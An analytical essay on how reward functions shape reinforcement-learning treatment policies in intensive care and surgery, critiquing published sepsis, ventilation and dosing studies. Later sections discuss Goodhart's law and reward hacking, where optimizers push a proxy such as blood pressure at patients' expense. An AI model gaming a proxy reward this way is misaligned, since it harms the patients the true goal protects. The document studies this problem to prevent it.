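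Rewards that accumulate over time can score a worse outcome above a better one. If each hour in range earns a point, a patient who spends three days on a vasopressor with a steady MAP earns more than one who recovers and leaves after a day. Deducting points for hours out of range instead removes the incentive to prolong treatment, but can make an early death score higher than a slow recovery. If each hour of low pressure loses 1 point, survival earns 15 and death loses 15, a patient who recovers after 31 hours of low pressure scores −16, while one who dies at once scores −15. The penalty for death has to be large enough that no survivor scores lower than a patient who dies.

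### Deductions for treatment

The 0.02 in the sedation reward penalizes drug use. Eghbali and colleagues included it because clinicians try to use as little sedative as they can. On average, their policy used less than half as much propofol as the clinicians, though slightly more fentanyl. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that, without such a penalty, a policy can keep increasing treatment in a way that masks a patient's deterioration, since the measurements improve while the drugs do damage that shows up later.

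In a simulated HIV treatment task described by Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, the prices are easy to read. The reward at each step is

r = −0.1 × V + 1,000 × E − 9,800 × d₁ − 180 × d₂

where V is the amount of virus, E is the number of immune cells that attack it, and d₁ and d₂ are 1 if the patient takes the first or second drug and 0 if not. The first drug is worth giving only if it eventually improves the other terms by more than 9,800 points, for instance by lowering V by 98,000 for one step. The second has to achieve less than a fiftieth of that.

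In the example of the patient with three possible doses, the high dose already carries a higher risk of AKI. A reward that deducts points for both AKI and vasopressor use therefore counts kidney damage twice if the vasopressor deduction is meant to cover the kidneys. That deduction would be reasonable for harms that the reward otherwise omits, such as the extra atrial fibrillation in SEPSISPAM. A flat deduction per unit also treats a given dose increase as equally harmful at the bottom and the top of the range, which simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong for most drugs.

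### A reward for blood pressure and kidneys during surgery

Adiyeke and colleagues' model for dosing during surgery has no price for drugs. They took 50,021 operations on 42,547 adults at one Florida hospital between 2014 and 2020, trained the model on the earlier 34,186 and tested it on the rest. Their reward has two terms:

- **Kidneys:** +15 if the patient has no AKI within three days of surgery, and −15 if the patient does.
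- **Blood pressure:** −1.75 for a 15-minute interval in which MAP is below 65 mm Hg, or more than 20% below the patient's own baseline.

The baseline is the patient's median MAP in the 48 hours before surgery. The typical baseline in the test data was 87 mm Hg, so for a typical patient the deduction starts at about 70, not 65. This design implies that patients who are used to a higher pressure need a higher pressure. The later trials of blood pressure targets in septic shock did not support that idea, though surgical patients are a different population.

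The model chose the same vasopressor level as the physicians in 69% of intervals, a higher one in 10% and a lower one in 21%. For fluids, its recommendation was within 0.05 ml/kg (about 3.5 ml for a 70 kg patient) of the actual dose in 41% of intervals, higher in 27% and lower in 32%. The 69% is less impressive given that patients received no vasopressor in at least half of the intervals, so a model that never recommended any would agree at least that often. The study's preprint, *Learning optimal treatment strategies for intraoperative hypotension using deep reinforcement learning* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also describes a penalty during training for departing from the physicians' pattern of doses, so some of the agreement is by design.

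Adiyeke and colleagues suggest that the model recommended less fluid and vasopressor because its inputs included the running totals of both, which may have helped it avoid giving too much. The totals can help a model recognize a risky state, but they can't by themselves make a high dose undesirable. Because the reward deducts nothing for drugs, any preference for lower doses must come from the imitation penalty or from an association in the records between heavier treatment and worse outcomes. That association may only reflect that sicker patients get more drugs.

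They also tried a reward based on stability, with +3 for a MAP in the normal range, −3 for a MAP outside it, and −3 for a sudden change of more than 20%. They rejected it because the resulting doses were less like the physicians' and higher returns were associated with more AKI instead of less.

The second reason is partly circular. The reward they kept lowers the return whenever AKI occurs, so high returns will almost always go with fewer injuries. The stability reward could have failed this test just because operations differ in length. Six hours of steady pressure earn 72 points and two hours earn 24, so long operations get high returns, and they may well carry more kidney risk whatever the anaesthetist does. The first reason again makes the physicians' choices the standard for a good dose, although the reward was supposed to make that unnecessary.

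### Adding the kidney points once or 24 times

The published article and the preprint's supplement do not make clear how often the model received the 15 points. The term "long-term reward" suggests that they were added or subtracted once per operation, but the equations in the supplement add the kidney term to the immediate reward without restricting it to the last interval. Taken literally, they add it every 15 minutes. The article says the team "evaluated a version" that applied the 15 points only at the end of surgery, which suggests that the main version did something else. But that sentence directly follows the description of the stability reward, so it is unclear which reward it refers to.

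The choice of treatment for the patient with three possible doses depends on the answer. The operation lasts six hours, or 24 intervals. The low dose leaves MAP below 65 for five hours, or 20 intervals, which subtracts 35 points. Its 20% risk of AKI gives an average kidney term of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9. The table shows the same calculation for all three doses, without discounting.

| Vasopressor dose | Blood pressure term | Average kidney term | Return if added once | Return if added 24 times |
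|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −35 | 9 | −26 | 181 |
| Middle | −21 | 6 | −15 | 123 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

The high dose ranks best if the kidney term is added once, but the low dose ranks best by a wide margin if the term is added in every interval. The study's discount factor of 0.99 doesn't change either ranking.

Each hour of low pressure lowers the reward by 7 points. Having an AKI instead of avoiding it lowers the reward by 30 points if the term counts once, equivalent to 4.3 hours of low pressure. If the term counts 24 times, the reward falls by 720 points, equivalent to 103 hours. The low and high doses tie when an AKI is as bad as 25 hours of low pressure, so the two versions favor different doses.

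Repeating the AKI term at every interval would also change the trade-off during the operation, because a Q-value includes only rewards from the current step onwards. An AKI would count 24 times in the Q-value at the first interval but only once at the last, so the same kidney injury would carry 24 times as much weight at the start of the operation as at the end. I can think of no medical reason for this, but implementing the equations literally would produce it.

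### Restricting the choice of reward

Prasad and colleagues propose to use the records to rule out unsuitable rewards before anyone relies on a policy. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a penalty for each complication. They call a set of weights admissible if the policy it produces passes two tests.

The first test checks whether the policy is consistent with past care. Under the proposed weights, the policy's estimated value must be within a chosen factor of the value clinicians achieved. The second test checks whether the records contain enough similar treatment to evaluate the policy. A cautious lower limit on the policy's value must not fall too far below the main estimate. If the proposed weights fail, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass.

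The method was tested on 6,883 admissions of patients who had been on a ventilator, with the policy deciding each hour whether to keep the patient on the machine. The reward penalizes more than 48 hours of ventilation, putting the breathing tube back in, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The policy's value was allowed to differ from the clinicians' by a factor of up to 1.8, and the lower limit was allowed to fall up to 40% below the estimate.

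| Starting weights (long ventilation, tube put back, abnormal signs) | Adjusted weights | Effective sample size, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8, 14 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304, 352 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32, 37 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16, 33 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of past patients whose treatment was similar enough to the new policy to help estimate its value. It rose in every case, but 14 or 33 patients out of a test set of 3,883 is still very few. The method works as intended in the first row. A reward that penalizes only long ventilation encourages removing the tube too soon, and the adjustment adds penalties for the consequences of doing so.

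In the third row, the penalty for having to put the tube back in has a weight of −0.21, which turns it into a bonus. The reward still passed both tests because they compare estimated values and don't check whether each term makes medical sense. A developer could easily prevent this by forbidding negative weights, but would have to anticipate the problem.

Prasad and colleagues argue for staying close to past care because, when a reward leads to very different treatment, the designer has more likely forgotten something important than discovered something new. That seems right for most first drafts of a reward, but staying close to past care also protects clinicians' habits, good or bad. In the ventilator data, the admissible weights clustered where the reward favours long ventilation, which they attribute to clinicians being too cautious about taking patients off the machine. A reward that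 correctly penalized this habit might fail the consistency test. Other methods go further and learn the weights from clinicians' choices.

### Is reward design the bottleneck?

In *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. They point out that healthcare, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score, so people have to construct, validate and interpret one. They want researchers to benchmark and publish rewards, and to get credit for them as contributions in their own right. Xu and colleagues agree about the bottleneck and say that no guidelines exist for designing effective clinical rewards.

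Reward design is probably not the only bottleneck. Even with a perfect reward, Q-values can be wrong because the records leave out doctors' reasons for their decisions. Those reasons are hard to recover, whereas many problems with rewards are easy to fix. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how many SOFA points a fall in lactate is worth, or that a sedation score never rises above −0.51. Adiyeke and colleagues would only need to add a sentence explaining when the model receives the 15 points.

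## How a different reward changes the recommended treatment

Developers can write a reward clearly and still have no firm basis for its weights, and a small change in one weight can reverse the recommended treatment. For the patient with three possible doses, suppose that the policy minimizes this cost:

cost = risk of AKI + w × hours with MAP below 65 mm Hg

The weight w sets how much AKI risk an hour of low pressure counts for. At w = 0.01, an hour counts as much as one percentage point of risk.

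| Vasopressor dose | Cost | At w = 0.039 | At w = 0.041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 + 5w | 0.395 | 0.405 |
| Middle | 0.30 + 3w | 0.417 | 0.423 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The recommended dose is low when w is below 0.04 and high when w is above it. Raising w from 0.039 to 0.041 therefore switches this patient to the high dose, which raises the risk of AKI from 20% to 40% and removes five hours of low pressure. Nobody has measured w, and an anaesthetist asked to estimate it might say "about 0.04" without realizing that a difference in the third decimal place can change the dose.

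Near the switching point, the two doses have almost the same penalty, so choosing between them hardly changes the reward. The choice matters much more to a patient who would set a different weight. If the patient would set w at 0.02, the penalty is 0.30 for the low dose and 0.40 for the high dose. A policy built with w = 0.041 would choose the high dose, leaving that patient worse off by the equivalent of 10 percentage points of AKI risk.

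The switching point also depends on the estimated risks, because it equals the difference in AKI risk divided by the difference in hours (0.20 / 5 = 0.04). If the difference in AKI risk were uncertain by 3.9 percentage points either way, as the difference in mortality was in the 65 Trial, the switching point could be anywhere from about 0.032 to 0.048.

Across a whole hospital the change is more gradual, because patients have different switching points. If these are spread evenly from 0.02 to 0.06, moving w from 0.039 to 0.041 changes the dose for 5% of patients, and moving it from 0.02 to 0.04 changes it for half of them. In experiments on real records, a new reward should therefore shift how often the policy chooses each dose. Adiyeke and colleagues saw such a shift with the stability reward they rejected, which led to doses less like the physicians'.

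### Adding blood pressure to a survival reward

Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of adding blood pressure to a survival reward. They used 20,496 intensive care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician, and largely followed the AI Clinician's method, including policy iteration.

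The first reward, taken from the AI Clinician, was +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The second also subtracted one point at each step for every mm Hg that MAP was below 65. A single step at a MAP of 55 therefore subtracts 10 points, equivalent to a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. The table shows what each policy chose for test patients with low blood pressure, with vasopressor doses in µg/kg/min.

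| Treatment chosen | Survival reward | Survival and MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor: none, or less than 0.08 | 39.6% | 49.6% |
| Vasopressor: 0.08–0.20 | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor: 0.20–0.45 | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor: more than 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

With the pressure term in the reward, the policy chose vasopressor doses above 0.20 in 36.7% of cases, up from 21.2% without it, but it also chose little or no vasopressor more often. Clinicians gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time.

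The policy with the pressure term also withheld fluid five times as often. Fluid raises blood pressure too, so the reward alone doesn't explain this. In the records, blood pressure probably recovered more slowly in patients who got more fluid, either because fluid worked less well or because doctors gave more of it to patients who were harder to treat.

Drudi and colleagues conclude that the pressure term helped the algorithm find a better policy. Their cautious estimate of its value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the survival-only policy. The two figures use different rewards, but the pressure term can only deduct points, so the policy trained with it would score at least 88.64 on survival alone. But policy iteration had already found the policy with the highest survival score in the model, so another policy can beat it only if the model of the patients or the evaluation is off by at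 least the gap between the two scores. That gap corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of survival, and with errors of that size it is weak evidence that either policy would save more patients.

The change in doses is more convincing. Both versions used the same data and methods, and policy iteration calculates the best policy for a given model exactly, so neural network training cannot have caused the difference. However, the algorithm that groups patients into 750 states starts from a random point, so its groupings can vary. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different groupings for the AI Clinician, but Drudi and colleagues do not report how much the doses vary between groupings.

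### Variation when the reward stays the same

An earlier experiment did measure this kind of variation. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network version of Q-learning on data from 7,956 patients with sepsis in the same database. They changed one part of the system at a time and trained each version from five random starting points.

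Even with the same reward, different random starts led to noticeably different vasopressor doses, although the policies had similar estimated values. For the invented patient at w = 0.041, the high dose beats the low dose by only 0.005, so a tiny error in a Q-value can reverse the choice. When two doses are nearly tied, either a small change in the reward weights or a different random start can change which one is recommended.

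Technical choices unrelated to the goal of treatment also changed the doses greatly. Leaving past treatment out of the state multiplied the recommended vasopressor dose by 1.6 to 1.8 and the fluid dose by 1.7 to 3.1. The policy gave a vasopressor 40% more often with four-hour time steps than with one-hour ones.

Lu and colleagues then changed the reward. Their standard version gave points at each step for an improvement in prognosis:

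r = ln(odds of death now) − ln(odds of death at the next step)

A separate model predicted the odds of dying within 30 days. If the predicted risk falls from 30% to 20%, the reward for that step is 0.54 points. The alternative rewards depended only on the patient's condition at the end of the stay or later. They combined the final SOFA score with survival time, and a constant C set the weight of survival time.

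All the end-of-stay rewards made high doses of fluid more frequent. At C = 100, the policy gave the highest fluid level 40% of the time. Doses also varied much more between random starts than with the standard reward.

Some of this difference may come from when the points arrive rather than from a long-term goal. Without discounting, the standard reward also measures long-term progress, because its points add up to the total improvement in log-odds over the stay, by the same cancellation as in reward shaping. The researchers also had to select policies differently. For the standard reward, they kept the random start that did best in an off-policy evaluation. That evaluation wasn't feasible for the end-of-stay rewards, so they used the Q-values themselves, which favours runs that overestimate.

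Comparing different values of C avoids both problems, because those rewards all arrive late and the selection method was the same. The doses still varied considerably with C, but results varied so much between random starts that it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to C.

### A different goal or better timing?

A survival reward arrives only at the end, so learning from it takes more data. Riachi and colleagues add that it makes estimates of a policy's value noisier. A comparison between a survival reward and one based on blood tests or organ scores therefore varies both the goal and how often the algorithm gets feedback.

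Some results from Xu and colleagues, who developed medR, help separate the two. They compared rewards in three tasks: fluid and vasopressor doses for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis doses for 857 patients. As in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), they used the same algorithm for every reward within a task. They then scored all the policies with one further reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in training. Scores closer to zero are better.

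| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, at the end | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Survival, spread over the steps | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| Measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and measurements | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR (written by GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| Clinicians' own treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |

For the second row, a language model read each patient's whole course, including the outcome, and assigned points to the steps it rated most important. The points added up to +15 for a survivor and −15 for a patient who died. The goal was still survival, but the algorithm got feedback earlier.

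In sepsis, spreading out the survival points closed about 85% of the gap between the survival reward and the measurement reward. Most of the apparent advantage of rewarding measurements may therefore come from better timing of the reward rather than a better goal. The test isn't perfect, because the reward also reflected the language model's estimate of which steps mattered, and the points were on a smaller scale than the ±100 in the first row. In ventilation, spreading out the survival points did better than rewarding measurements.

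The dialysis results show no such pattern. The confidence intervals for those policies are 26 to 36 points wide, so the differences between rewards could easily be due to chance. In sepsis, the intervals for medR and the measurement reward also overlap, but the survival reward does clearly worse than both. This fits Lu and colleagues' 2020 finding that end-of-stay rewards are harder to learn from.

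All these scores depend on what DeepSeek-R1 selected to reward. Xu and colleagues report that medR's policy for sepsis scored 77.3% higher than the clinicians, but a percentage difference on this scale has no clinical meaning. Adding 100 points to every score would change the percentage but not the ranking.

Changing the reward had little effect on how often the policies agreed with clinicians. Among sepsis patients who survived, the policies matched the clinicians' vasopressor level in 78.0% of steps with the survival reward and 78.5% with medR. For fluid, they matched in 30.0% and 33.8% of steps. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the algorithm used for this task, considers only actions similar to those in the records, which limits how much the reward can change the recommended treatment. Two policies can also match clinicians equally often but recommend different treatments.

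Xu and colleagues report that the hand-written rewards tended to produce higher doses than medR. This follows almost directly from medR's penalty for treatment. In a sample sepsis reward from the paper, the score for the patient's measurements runs from 0 to 1, and an hour at the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. Two hours at those doses therefore offset the largest possible improvement in that score. medR's lower doses confirm that the reward affects treatment, but they are not independent evidence that less treatment is better.

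### Rewards built from different sepsis criteria

It is harder to isolate the effect of the goal when an algorithm also chooses the weights. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, trained policies on records of 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III with seven rewards. They built these from three pairs of measurements:

- **Organ failure:** the SOFA score and quick SOFA, a simplified bedside version.
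- **Shock:** MAP and lactate.
- **Predictors of death:** the oxygen level in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. A separate model had picked these out as the most important for mortality.

Each reward scored the hourly changes in its measurements. The researchers set the weights using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from clinicians' behaviour.

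| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ failure | 14.5% |
| Shock | 17.2% |
| Predictors of death | 14.7% |
| Organ failure and shock | 14.1% |
| Organ failure and predictors of death | 13.9% |
| Shock and predictors of death | 11.3% |
| All three | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |

The shock measurements gave the worst result on their own, yet they are part of the best combination. Yu and Huang take this as support for combining guideline measurements with predictors of death. But the algorithm estimated new weights for each combination, so MAP and lactate may have had quite different weights in the two rewards. The differences between rows could come from the measurements, the weights or the training run. The lactate term, as printed, is positive when lactate rises, so it makes medical sense only if the algorithm gave it a negative weight.

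Yu and Huang derived the mortality figures from each policy's estimated return, using a curve that relates returns to deaths in past records. The figures can be compared fairly only if all the returns are in the same units, which is hard to ensure when the rewards contain different measurements and weights.

The similarity of the doses is another reason for caution. All seven policies most often chose medium doses of both fluid and vasopressor, yet their estimated mortality differed by up to 5.9 percentage points. Policies with similar overall doses can treat individual patients differently, but a gap that large needs stronger evidence.

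On average, the policies recommended 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave. Yu and Huang report that clinicians most often gave high doses of both. In Drudi and colleagues' data, from the same database, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor even when blood pressure was low. This conflict may arise because the two teams selected patients and divided up doses differently, but it makes the size of those reductions hard to trust.

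### How the reward affects which method looks best

Researchers also use rewards to compare learning algorithms, and which one performs best can depend on the reward. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten sepsis treatment policies using MIMIC-III. Four came from reinforcement learning and one from a supervised model that imitated clinicians. The other five were naive rules, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum. The comparison covered three rewards, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five random starts, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

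One reward, taken from the AI Clinician, gave +100 if the patient survived to hospital discharge and −100 if not. Another was the formula from Raghu and colleagues, based on SOFA and lactate. The third used NEWS2, a British early warning score based mainly on vital signs. It deducted the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, at every four-hour step, and deducted another point for death.

On the full test set, a basic deep Q-network came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did with the survival reward. With the SOFA and lactate reward, the supervised model came first more often than any reinforcement learning method. A paper that tested only one of these rewards could have recommended a different algorithm depending on which one it used.

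The ranking also depended on the performance measure. With the NEWS2 reward, the deep Q-network had an estimated return of −3.79, better than the doctors' −4.39. But its F1 score for matching the doctors' choices was only 0.06, compared with 0.33 for conservative Q-learning. Random dosing also beat the doctors, with an estimated return of −3.84. Luo and colleagues treat a win for a naive rule as a warning that the evaluation is unreliable.

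Under the NEWS2 reward, a patient who dies within the first four hours scores better than the average patient treated by the doctors. The patient who dies loses at most 2 points, while the doctors' patients lost 4.39 on average. Better estimates of the return would not fix this, because the problem is in the reward itself.

Luo and colleagues repeated the training, so they could also see how much of a ranking might be due to chance. With the NEWS2 reward, conservative Q-learning had an estimated return of −4.10, with a spread of 1.43 across random starts. This spread is more than five times the difference between its estimated return and that of random dosing. The experiment gives good evidence that rankings are unstable, but it does not directly show how each reward changes the doses for a given patient.

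*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) came closer to varying a single weight, as in the invented example. It used data from 1,118 Dutch intensive care admissions of COVID-19 patients on ventilators. The interim part of the reward was based on how well the lungs exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the final part on death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. The researchers trained 69,120 models using six different ratios between the weights of the two parts, the largest 32 times the smallest, and derived two policies from each model.

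Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under the balance used to train them. When Roggeveen and colleagues scored these policies under the other five balances, 44% no longer performed well. The measurements, patients and policies were the same in both rounds, so the change in balance directly caused the lower scores. Some of those policies may already have been fragile, since picking the best eighth from a large set of noisy estimates also picks policies that scored well by luck.

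The 56% that passed may be more useful, because a hospital could consider them without first agreeing on an exact balance. This approach works when some policy is acceptable under every reasonable weighting. For the patient with three possible doses, that depends on how much worse than the best dose people would accept. The high dose is 0.10 worse than the low dose at w = 0.02 and 0.10 better at w = 0.06. No weighting selects the middle dose, but it is at most 0.08 worse than the best dose across that range.

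## When the rewarded measurement improves and the patient does not

In septic shock, the body makes too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. The experimental drug 546C88 narrows the vessels and raises blood pressure by blocking the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (López et al., 2004) tested the drug in 797 patients at 124 intensive care units. According to *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality*, patients could enter if their mean arterial pressure (MAP) stayed below 70 mm Hg despite fluids, or if they needed a vasopressor to keep it at 70. Staff added either 546C88 or a placebo to normal treatment, adjusted the infusion to hold MAP between 70 and 90, and tried to withdraw other vasopressors.

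*Vasopressor Therapy* reports that 546C88 narrowed the vessels as expected. Of the 439 patients on the drug, 259 (59%) had died by day 28, compared with 174 of the 358 (49%) on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early.

A smaller trial of the same drug had measured blood flow as well as pressure. Watson, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, gave 312 patients the drug or a placebo for up to 72 hours. Median MAP stayed at 70 or above in both groups. Patients on 546C88 needed less of other vasopressors, but their hearts pumped less blood and delivered less oxygen. A drug that narrows the vessels enough can hold pressure steady while flow falls. Watson and colleagues saw "no substantive untoward consequences" of these changes. The trial's main outcome was whether shock had resolved by 72 hours, not survival.

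The cause of the extra deaths is less certain. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* attributes most of them to cardiovascular failure, possibly because the blood vessels narrowed too much. It also notes that nitric oxide keeps platelets from clumping and helps immune cells, so blocking it could cause harm unrelated to blood flow. In a trial of 398 patients with cardiogenic shock, a similar drug raised blood pressure but had no clinical benefit. In sheep with septic shock, blocking the enzyme restored blood pressure but not kidney function, according to *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock*.

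### How a good measure becomes a bad target

Blood pressure is a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for the goal that matters. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

Under ordinary care, blood pressure (the proxy) and organ function (the goal) move together. In hospital records, patients with lower pressure had more acute kidney injury, and a patient whose infection is clearing usually regains both pressure and organ function. An optimizer, however, selects whatever treatment raises the proxy. It cannot clear the infection on demand, but it can raise pressure by narrowing the vessels, whether or not the organs benefit. The correlation in the records came mostly from patients who were getting better, so it is weak evidence about patients whose pressure rose for another reason.

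*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this account into a definition. A proxy reward has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy, such as usual care, produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. A policy that improves on usual care by less than it could have doesn't count as reward hacking. In each of five test environments, the proxy and true rewards correlated under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's level.

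*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that as training on a proxy reward continues, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls. A developer who checks only the early stages of training may therefore see the patient's outcome and the proxy improve together, and miss a later decline in the patient's outcome.

### A theorem about rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this decline is inevitable. Its model describes the world by several attributes, and the person's utility increases with each of them. Once the limited resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the optimizer keeps raising the proxy as far as the limits allow.

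In this invented example, a patient has a blood pressure score p and a kidney score k, both at least 0, and treatment can reach any combination where p² + k² ≤ 100. The patient's utility is p + k, but the reward counts only p.

| Stage of optimization | Pressure score | Kidney score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| No more free improvement | 4.4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Highest utility | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
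| Past the best point | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Highest reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The patient ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If the kidney score were still above 0, lowering it slightly would allow a higher pressure score, so the reward could still increase.

Their main theorem shows that an optimizer that keeps increasing the proxy reward will eventually push utility below any minimum acceptable level, however low. If acceptable states exist, one of them has the highest proxy reward among the acceptable ones. From that state, the optimizer can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise a rewarded one, which increases the proxy reward further. The new state must be unacceptable, because no acceptable state has a proxy reward that high.

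The argument needs two conditions. The acceptable, achievable states must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the example, the kidney score can't fall below 0, so utility is never below 10 after full optimization. A patient with a pressure score of 2 and a kidney score of 7 would start at a utility of 9 and gain from full optimization, even though the reward ignores the kidneys.

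For a real blood pressure reward that leaves out the kidneys, some of the assumptions hold better than others:

- **The omitted attribute can fall far enough.** This is plausible, since kidney failure can mean dialysis or death. The harm has a limit, but it doesn't need to be unlimited to exceed the benefit of a higher pressure.
- **Gains in pressure cost kidney function.** This holds only for some patients. When pressure is too low for the kidneys to keep their flow steady, raising it can help both.
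- **More pressure is always better.** This is false for MAP itself. A reward for staying in a target range stops rising inside the range, so the theorem does not cover it.
- **The optimizer goes all the way.** A policy trained on past records has a limited range of doses, and may stop while the patient is still gaining.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to check for harm, but it doesn't predict that every pressure-only reward will cause it.

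Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes fixed or revising the proxy as circumstances change. In the second approach, a person regularly updates the proxy to reward the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, this means rewarding pressure until both scores reach 7.1 and then stopping, which gives the highest possible utility. Anaesthetists do something similar when they first raise a dangerously low blood pressure and then attend to the kidneys. A developer who trains a policy once on a fixed reward can't make these revisions.

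### The blood glucose experiment

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens as the optimizer becomes more capable. One of its four environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the program chooses the next insulin dose based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses.

The proxy reward was based on a medical risk score for dangerously low blood glucose. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they gave so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. The cost rose gradually with network size, but for four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tried across all environments, the true reward dropped suddenly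 at some level of capability. Another four proxies did no harm.

The glucose result is an odd example of harm because the patient's measured health improved. At those prices, an extra 100 units of insulin cost $32 and pay for themselves if they lower the chance of an emergency visit by 2.4 percentage points. A patient who would pay far more than $1,350 to avoid an episode might prefer the larger network's treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in the same simulator, making health the true reward and saving money the proxy. Both choices are defensible, so calling either reward "true" assumes an answer to a question that clinicians and patients disagree about.

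Later work by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also treated health as the goal. They started from the cost-saving proxy and learned a correction to it from comparisons of simulated patient courses. Their method beat all the alternatives they tried. The repaired reward was a better proxy but still a proxy, and when they trained the glucose policy on it for longer, the policy's results eventually got worse. The comparisons came from the simulator's true reward, not from doctors.

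Having a language model write the reward does not avoid the problem. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a model a detailed description of the health reward, written by another model that had read the reward's code. The reward it wrote had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the true one, meaning the two rewards ranked about 60% of pairs of patient courses the same way. When a language model with the same description instead compared pairs of imagined courses, and an algorithm fitted the reward's weights to its answers, the correlation was 0.84, or about 92% of pairs. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Writing the reward directly did just as well, also at 0.84, when the goal was mainly to save money.

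### Adding the missing term

Developers can add a missing goal to the reward, as Adiyeke and colleagues did with AKI, but other goals may still be missing. In the 546C88 trial, fewer deaths in the drug group came from multiple organ failure and more from cardiovascular causes. Adding only a penalty for organ failure to the reward might have made the drug look better.

If survival were added to the reward with enough weight, the extra deaths on 546C88 would outweigh its benefit to blood pressure. Drudi and colleagues' reward gives +100 for survival and −100 for death, and deducts one point per four-hour step for each mm Hg of MAP below 65. The extra mortality on 546C88 would lower this score by about 21 points on average. If the drug prevented three steps at a MAP of 55 in a typical patient, it would gain 30 points and score higher overall, despite ten more deaths per 100 patients.

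*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for a means to the goal causes severe misalignment. The agent can wait in an ordinary state, enter a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, or reach the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state for a long time. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each moment in the useful state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever, because the agent can collect M so rarely, even though the true reward for staying there is negative.

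Rewarding every hour that a patient's MAP stays in a target range creates the same incentive to prolong treatment. Potential-based shaping avoids this incentive, and a fixed maximum length of treatment, such as the AI Clinician's 72 hours, weakens it.

### Capping the proxy

Developers can also stop rewarding pressure beyond a certain point. In the invented example with two scores, capping the pressure score at 9 raises the patient's utility from 10 to 13.4, if the optimizer lowers the kidney score no further than necessary. Capping the reward at a MAP of 65 mm Hg would remove the incentive to aim for 80–85 mm Hg, the target that increased deaths in OPTPRESS.

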